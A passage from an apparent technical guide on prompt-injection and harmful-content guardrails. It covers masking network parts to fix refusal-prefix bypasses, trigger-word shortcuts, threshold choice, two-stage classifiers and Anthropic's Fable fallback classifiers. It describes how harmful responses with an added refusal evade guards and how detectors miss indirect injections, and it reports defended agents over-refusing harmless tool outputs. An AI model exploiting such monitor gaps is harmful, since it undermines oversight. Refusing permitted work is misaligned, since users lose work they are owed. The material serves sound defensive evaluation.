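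Feng and colleagues repaired guardrails without retraining them. They looked for the parts of each network that let a harmful response pass when it contained a refusal, and switched those parts off. These were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and individual neurons in the layers between the attention layers.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 300 cases in which the guard detects a harmful response but passes it once a refusal is added at the start.
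2. Give every head and neuron a switch, and freeze all the model's original weights.
3. Train the switches so that the parts left on give the right verdicts, while the parts switched off would reproduce the mistaken ones if used in their place.
4. Set the output of the parts that are off to zero permanently.

In symbols, the training minimises

L = 10 × L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_size

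M is the set of parts left on, and 1 − M is the set switched off. The first term penalises departures from the correct outputs, including those for ordinary refusals and compliant responses, so the guard can still recognise a real refusal. The second term penalises a switched-off set that fails to reproduce the error, and the third keeps that set small. Between 0.7% and 8.6% of the parts were switched off, depending on the guard, and the training fitted on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

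The flip rate is the share of harmful responses that get past a guard when a refusal is added. Averaged across seven guards, it fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuardTest and from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis2 test set. WildGuard-7B improved the most, from 37.72% to 2.85% on WildGuardTest. The two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning first, still failed on 11.70% and 8.51%. Although the training cases had the refusal only at the start, the failure rate with a refusal at the end also fell, from 12.17% to 2.82%. The main tests used the same three phrases as the training, so they are weaker evidence of how the guards handle new wording.

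Feng and colleagues say that normal performance was broadly preserved, because the average F1 score for harmfulness on WildGuardTest fell only from 75.26 to 74.96. But the average detection rate rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, and F1 can stay level when detection rises only if false alarms rise too. The published scores imply that false alarms rose for all seven guards, from an average of about 3.7% of the 1,406 unharmful responses to 5.8%. For Llama Guard 3 1B, they rose from 79 to 168. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the guards labelling more responses harmful in general. This seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement for WildGuard-7B, whose false alarms rose only from 29 to 47, but a comparison at equal false-alarm rates would settle the question.

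Masking is most useful when retraining is impractical, such as when a guard's developer has not released the training data. It requires access to the model's weights and enough examples of one known failure. A developer who controls the data should also add the missing examples of harmful responses that contain refusals, because otherwise the next version of the model will learn the same shortcut.

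### Why deleting or blocking the words fails

Deleting the suspect words from the training data, or from every prompt before classification, is a weak repair because it hides part of the attacks that use words such as "ignore". The classifier can also still recognize a source by the rest of its style. Similarly, when Fomin zeroed 22 shortcut features, accuracy on unseen datasets barely changed because the classifier could use others instead.

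The opposite approach is to block every prompt that contains a listed word. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and that the list contains the invented word, which occurs in 2% of attacks and 0.05% of benign prompts. In a million prompts, blocking that word would stop 20 of the 1,000 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts. The word looked like good evidence in training because 91% of the prompts containing it were attacks, but that share was high only because attacks were so common in the training data. Longer lists can have the same problem. Shire and Kim's list of suspicious phrases flagged a much larger share of harmless security-related prompts than of attacks.

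A list of exceptions that lets flagged prompts through if they contain a known trigger word is worse still. The words are on the list because they are common in attacks, so the exceptions would let through many prompts that the classifier was right to flag. The list of trigger words is useful for choosing which examples to write and which to test.

### Retesting after every retraining

Every repair can create a new shortcut, as the 435 added attacks probably did for InjecGuard. The developer should therefore repeat the checks after each retraining, even if only a few examples have changed:

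1. Recount words, formats and lengths by label and source in the new training data. Check the additions separately, because a batch written by one model can have a style of its own.
2. Train at least three to five versions with different random seeds. If the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points means little.
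3. Scan the vocabulary again, since the list of trigger words may have changed.
4. Run the old and new classifiers on the same matched pairs, and count the verdicts that changed in each direction. Include clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks, in formats that the repair did not cover.
5. Test on unseen datasets, and report each one separately. At least one set of harmless prompts should come from a different source and a different writer than the repair data.
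6. Train a simple baseline on length, position and format alone. If it scores nearly as well as the guardrail, the test is too easy to show that the repair worked.
7. Compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, so that a general shift in scores doesn't pass for a repair.

Kale and Vishwanath recommend reporting a baseline of this kind, the comparison with clean twins, and the share of successful attacks stopped while false alarms stay within a fixed limit. It also helps to decide beforehand how much detection the developer is willing to lose, because a drop in false alarms can look like a success even when the classifier misses more attacks. With 2,000 added sentences instead of 500, InjecGuard made 61 fewer false alarms on NotInject, but the share of attacks it caught fell by 9.4 percentage points.

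## Setting the threshold between missed attacks and false alarms

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either missed attacks or false alarms but increases the other. Correcting the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words can reduce both, because it changes the scores.

Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical classifier on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, 20 of which contain a trigger word, and will accept at most ten false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 90 attacks but raises 24 false alarms, 16 of them on prompts with the trigger word. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false alarms to ten, eight of them on prompts with the word, but the classifier then catches only 75 attacks. If a repair makes the classifier treat those 20 prompts like other harmless prompts and doesn't change the attacks' scores, the developer can return to 0.5, where the classifier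 catches 90 attacks and raises about eight false alarms.

### False alarms in a million prompts

Attacks are rare in most traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an application receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
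| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |

In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

If 1% of the prompts were attacks, 48% of the first classifier's alarms would be real. Kale and Vishwanath assume this 1% attack rate in their cost estimates, and note that it is higher than estimates for web pages but close to an estimate for résumés. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks. On a test set where 17% of the prompts were attacks, 82% of the alarms from the Singapore government's judge were real. If only one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, about 2% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates.

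Now suppose 2% of the benign prompts contain a trigger word, and the first classifier flags half of those. These 19,980 prompts cause 9,990 false alarms, and the other benign prompts cause 9,790 more. The total roughly doubles, to 19,800, and only 4% of alarms are real. A stricter threshold helps little if the classifier still flags half of the prompts that contain a trigger word. The second classifier's false alarms would then rise from 999 to about 11,000.

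If attacks are rare in the traffic but made up a much larger share of the training data, the classifier's scores will be too high. A prompt that scores above 0.5 may still be much more likely to be benign than an attack.

### Detection at very low false-alarm rates

Jacob and colleagues made an early case for measuring injection detectors at very low false-alarm rates in January 2025. They chose a target rate, found the threshold that produced it, and then measured detection. These are some of their results, with detection in percent at three false-alarm rates:

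| Detector | AUROC | At 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 6.6 |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa version | 0.976 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| PromptShield, Llama 8B version | 0.998 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 65.3 |

AUROC is a poor predictor of how many attacks a classifier catches at a low false-alarm rate. PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and more at 0.1%. The two versions of PromptShield differ by only 0.022 in AUROC, yet one catches more than twice as many attacks as the other at 1%. In the million-prompt example, the Llama version of PromptShield would catch 948 attacks with 9,990 false alarms at 1%, or 653 attacks with 999 false alarms at 0.1%.

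PromptGuard's default threshold of 0.5 gave a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, which Jacob and colleagues doubted any model provider would accept. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the rate down to about 1%. A developer who tries only round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9 could easily miss the useful range.

Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The lowest false-alarm rates also depend on very few prompts. The Llama version caught 47.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which means at most 12 false alarms because the test set had about 24,000 prompts in all.

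A company that provides a language model might screen ordinary chats as well as the structured prompts that applications send. Jacob and colleagues found that including chats in the training data greatly reduced false alarms on chats. But with thresholds set to flag 0.05% of benign application prompts, it also lowered the share of attacks detected in application data from 70.9% to 53.7%. A detector that won't be used on chats may therefore do better without them in its training data.

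Later detectors have done well at low false-alarm rates, but mostly on familiar data. Kale and Vishwanath's repaired probe, for example, caught fewer successful attacks in new applications than in familiar ones. Their text-only filter caught 87% of successful attacks in new applications when they set the threshold on each application's own traffic, but only 38% when they used the threshold from the training applications.

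A strict threshold can hide a shortcut. In familiar applications, the standard probe flagged nearly all harmless look-alikes at a threshold of 0.5, but only 22% at the threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs. The probe still gives look-alikes higher scores than it should, so the false alarms will return if someone lowers the threshold to catch more attacks.

### Guards at fixed thresholds

Many buyers run a guardrail at its default setting. In February 2026, Fomin compared two injection detectors at their default settings and found opposite problems. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, which would mean about 823,000 false alarms in the million-prompt example. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts and caught every attempt to extract hidden information, but it caught only 8% of indirect injections. It also caught none of the plainly harmful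 requests, which injection detectors aren't designed to catch.

These results don't show which detector ranks prompts better, because a higher threshold might make Deepset's usable. Fomin reports that raising a probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut false alarms from 6.8% to 3.7%, but also cut detection of indirect injections from 66.7% to 53.1%. PromptGuard 2 caught only 37.3% of these injections, but its false-alarm rate was 0.4%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and all the attacks were indirect injections, about 9% of PromptGuard 2's alarms would be real, compared with about 1% of the probe's at 0.9. In a separate comparison at equal false-alarm rates, however, the probe did better on indirect injections.

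A judge that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to change its instructions. Fomin tried four versions with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, on 10,054 prompts. The last column applies the results to traffic with one attack per 1,000 prompts:

| Instructions | Indirect injections caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
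| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Tells the judge to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

Mentioning indirect injection reduced both missed attacks and false alarms compared with the basic request, so rewording doesn't always trade one for the other. The security-analyst version caught nearly all attacks, but it flagged 91.1% of harmless e-mails in one dataset. Anyone who changes a judge's instructions should measure both error rates again, even if the change looks minor.

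### A cheap filter before a slower check

A two-stage design makes it affordable for the first classifier to raise many false alarms. A cheap filter reads everything and sends suspicious prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and flags 5% of benign prompts, and the second flags 95% of the attacks and 2% of the benign prompts it receives, the combined rates are

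detection = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%

false alarms = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

The second stage can't recover an attack that the first one passes, so the first needs a low threshold.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

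1. A probe reads Sonnet's activations during every exchange.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the response together with the prompt.
3. The system combines the two results, giving the probe's log-odds a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45. It flags the exchange if the total is high enough.

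Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 sent to the second stage and 500 flagged for refusal.

They compare four versions. The first two columns are percentages, and the last gives the number of serious vulnerabilities that people found while trying to break each system:

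| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous system | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 in 198,000 |

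A probe's clearest advantage is that it saves compute. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it reads every exchange while the larger one reads only about 10%, so the small one accounts for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe removes almost all of that share.

The evidence on false alarms is less clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the original system. But the paper gives 0.05% as the share of all traffic, which includes any correctly flagged attacks. The 87% drop is also calculated from an older figure of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

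The improvement in security is also uncertain. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but they would uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, nobody found a way to make the final system answer all eight test questions in detail, despite more than 1,700 hours of trying.

A second stage reduces false alarms only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both learned the same trigger word from the same data, the second would repeat many of the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests. A developer should therefore test harmless prompts containing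 trigger words on each stage separately and on both together.

### False refusals by agents

An agent reads many pieces of text during one task, and the guardrail can raise a false alarm on each one. If f is the chance of a false alarm on one harmless tool output and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)²⁰. That is 18% when f is 1% and 2% when f is 0.1%. If any false alarm stops the task, a rate that seems tolerable for single prompts could make the agent unreliable.

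*The Autonomy Tax* (March 2026) measured failures in agents whose underlying models had training against injections, with no separate classifier. The researchers gave each model 97 AgentDojo tasks with a limit of ten steps, and added attack-like phrases to tool outputs at random. They also tested the 61 harmless technical texts described earlier and 289 attacks. All results are percentages:

| Model | Valid first action | Tasks that ran out of steps | Harmless texts refused | Attacks refused |
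|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 96.9 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 22.7 | 19.6 | 70.5 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 52.6 | 36.1 | 24.6 | 26.7 |
| Mistral, original | 97.9 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 23.7 | 85.6 | 54.5 | 18.0 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 53.6 | 99.0 | 36.1 | 6.6 |

Missed attacks and false alarms both increased in three of the four defended models, so the training did more than make the models stricter. *The Autonomy Tax* attributes all the failures to shortcut learning, but trigger words in tool outputs can't explain the invalid first actions, because the models hadn't read any tool outputs yet. With StruQ, most of these invalid actions were malformed commands, which could mean the training damaged the model's ability to use tools.

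Llama 3 with StruQ failed the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them, which doesn't fit the paper's argument that early failures lead to endless retries. Some defence training also does less damage. With Meta's own version of SecAlign, a Llama 3.1 model took a valid first action on 94.8% of tasks and ran out of steps on 14.4%, though the share of attacks it refused fell from 79.6% to 68.0%.

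### Flagged requests on Claude Fable

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it considered misuse of the model potentially catastrophic. At launch, requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers) went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests Anthropic intended to catch, and it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

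Rates for some users can also be much higher than the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model sooner. The blocked queries included a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what to allow, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement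 gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how much detection changed.

Anthropic also tried hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models. In a post that Willison quotes on his blog, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It made the safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

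Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 may answer |
| Some work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 may answer |
| Attempts to extract Claude's reasoning | Blocked, with no other model answering |

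Switching is automatic in Claude's apps, but developers using the API must set it up themselves. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material that Claude reads, so text the user never typed can trigger them. If the user switches back to Fable, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. Anthropic bills for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in the categories where it says false alarms are least common.

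False alarms remain a problem in cybersecurity. In its September 2026 documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable. The classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signs of whether an account is trustworthy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes a two-stage cybersecurity check on Opus 5 that includes a probe run on every request.

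Anthropic attributes many of Fable's false alarms to the deliberately broad limits. None of these sources gives error rates for particular words or compares matched prompts, so they are not evidence that trigger words caused the false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold for one application

1. Take a recent random sample of the application's own prompts, and keep it out of training.
2. Have people read the highest-scoring prompts and remove any attacks.
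3. Find the threshold that gives the target false-alarm rate on the remaining prompts.
4. Measure detection at that threshold on attacks from unseen sources.
5. Report both errors for each source and for each group of prompts that share a suspect word or format.
6. Estimate the cost of each error, and compare the total with the cost at nearby thresholds.
7. Repeat the procedure when the traffic or the classifier changes.

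The second step matters because even a few attacks can distort a strict threshold. Suppose a sample of 10,000 prompts contains ten attacks, nine of which score higher than any benign prompt. If a developer assumes the whole sample is benign and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of it, or ten prompts, the classifier will flag nine attacks and one benign prompt. The true false-alarm rate is 0.01% instead of the intended 0.1%, and the classifier will miss more attacks than necessary.

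The sample also has to be large. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign prompts produce about ten false alarms, with a standard error of about three, while 100,000 prompts produce about 100, with a standard error of about ten. Prompts containing a particular word need their own sample, because a random sample may include very few of them. The developer can search older traffic for these prompts or use trigger-word test sets. Testing these samples at a lower threshold too can reveal a shortcut that a strict threshold would hide.

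For the costs, let N be the number of prompts, and let C_miss and C_false be the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm:

total cost = N × [π(1 − d) × C_miss + (1 − π)f × C_false]

In the million-prompt example, raising the threshold so that detection falls from 90% to 70% and the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% misses 200 more attacks but avoids 8,991 false alarms. The higher threshold is better only if a missed attack does less than about 45 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true of a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but probably not of an agent that can send money. Passing a flagged request to a weaker model usually inconveniences the user less than refusing it, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify.

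After launch, the developer should track the share of prompts that the classifier flags. If it normally flags about 100 a day, the daily count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about ten, so a jump to 150 is worth investigating. The cause could be a wave of attacks, or a new product whose name contains a trigger word. Reading a sample of the flagged prompts should show which it is.

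Missed attacks are harder to find. In the million-prompt example, the classifier with 90% detection lets through about 989,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers are more likely to find missed attacks by reading prompts that scored just below the threshold. Some missed attacks will have very low scores, so developers should also regularly test the classifier on new prompts that are known to be attacks.
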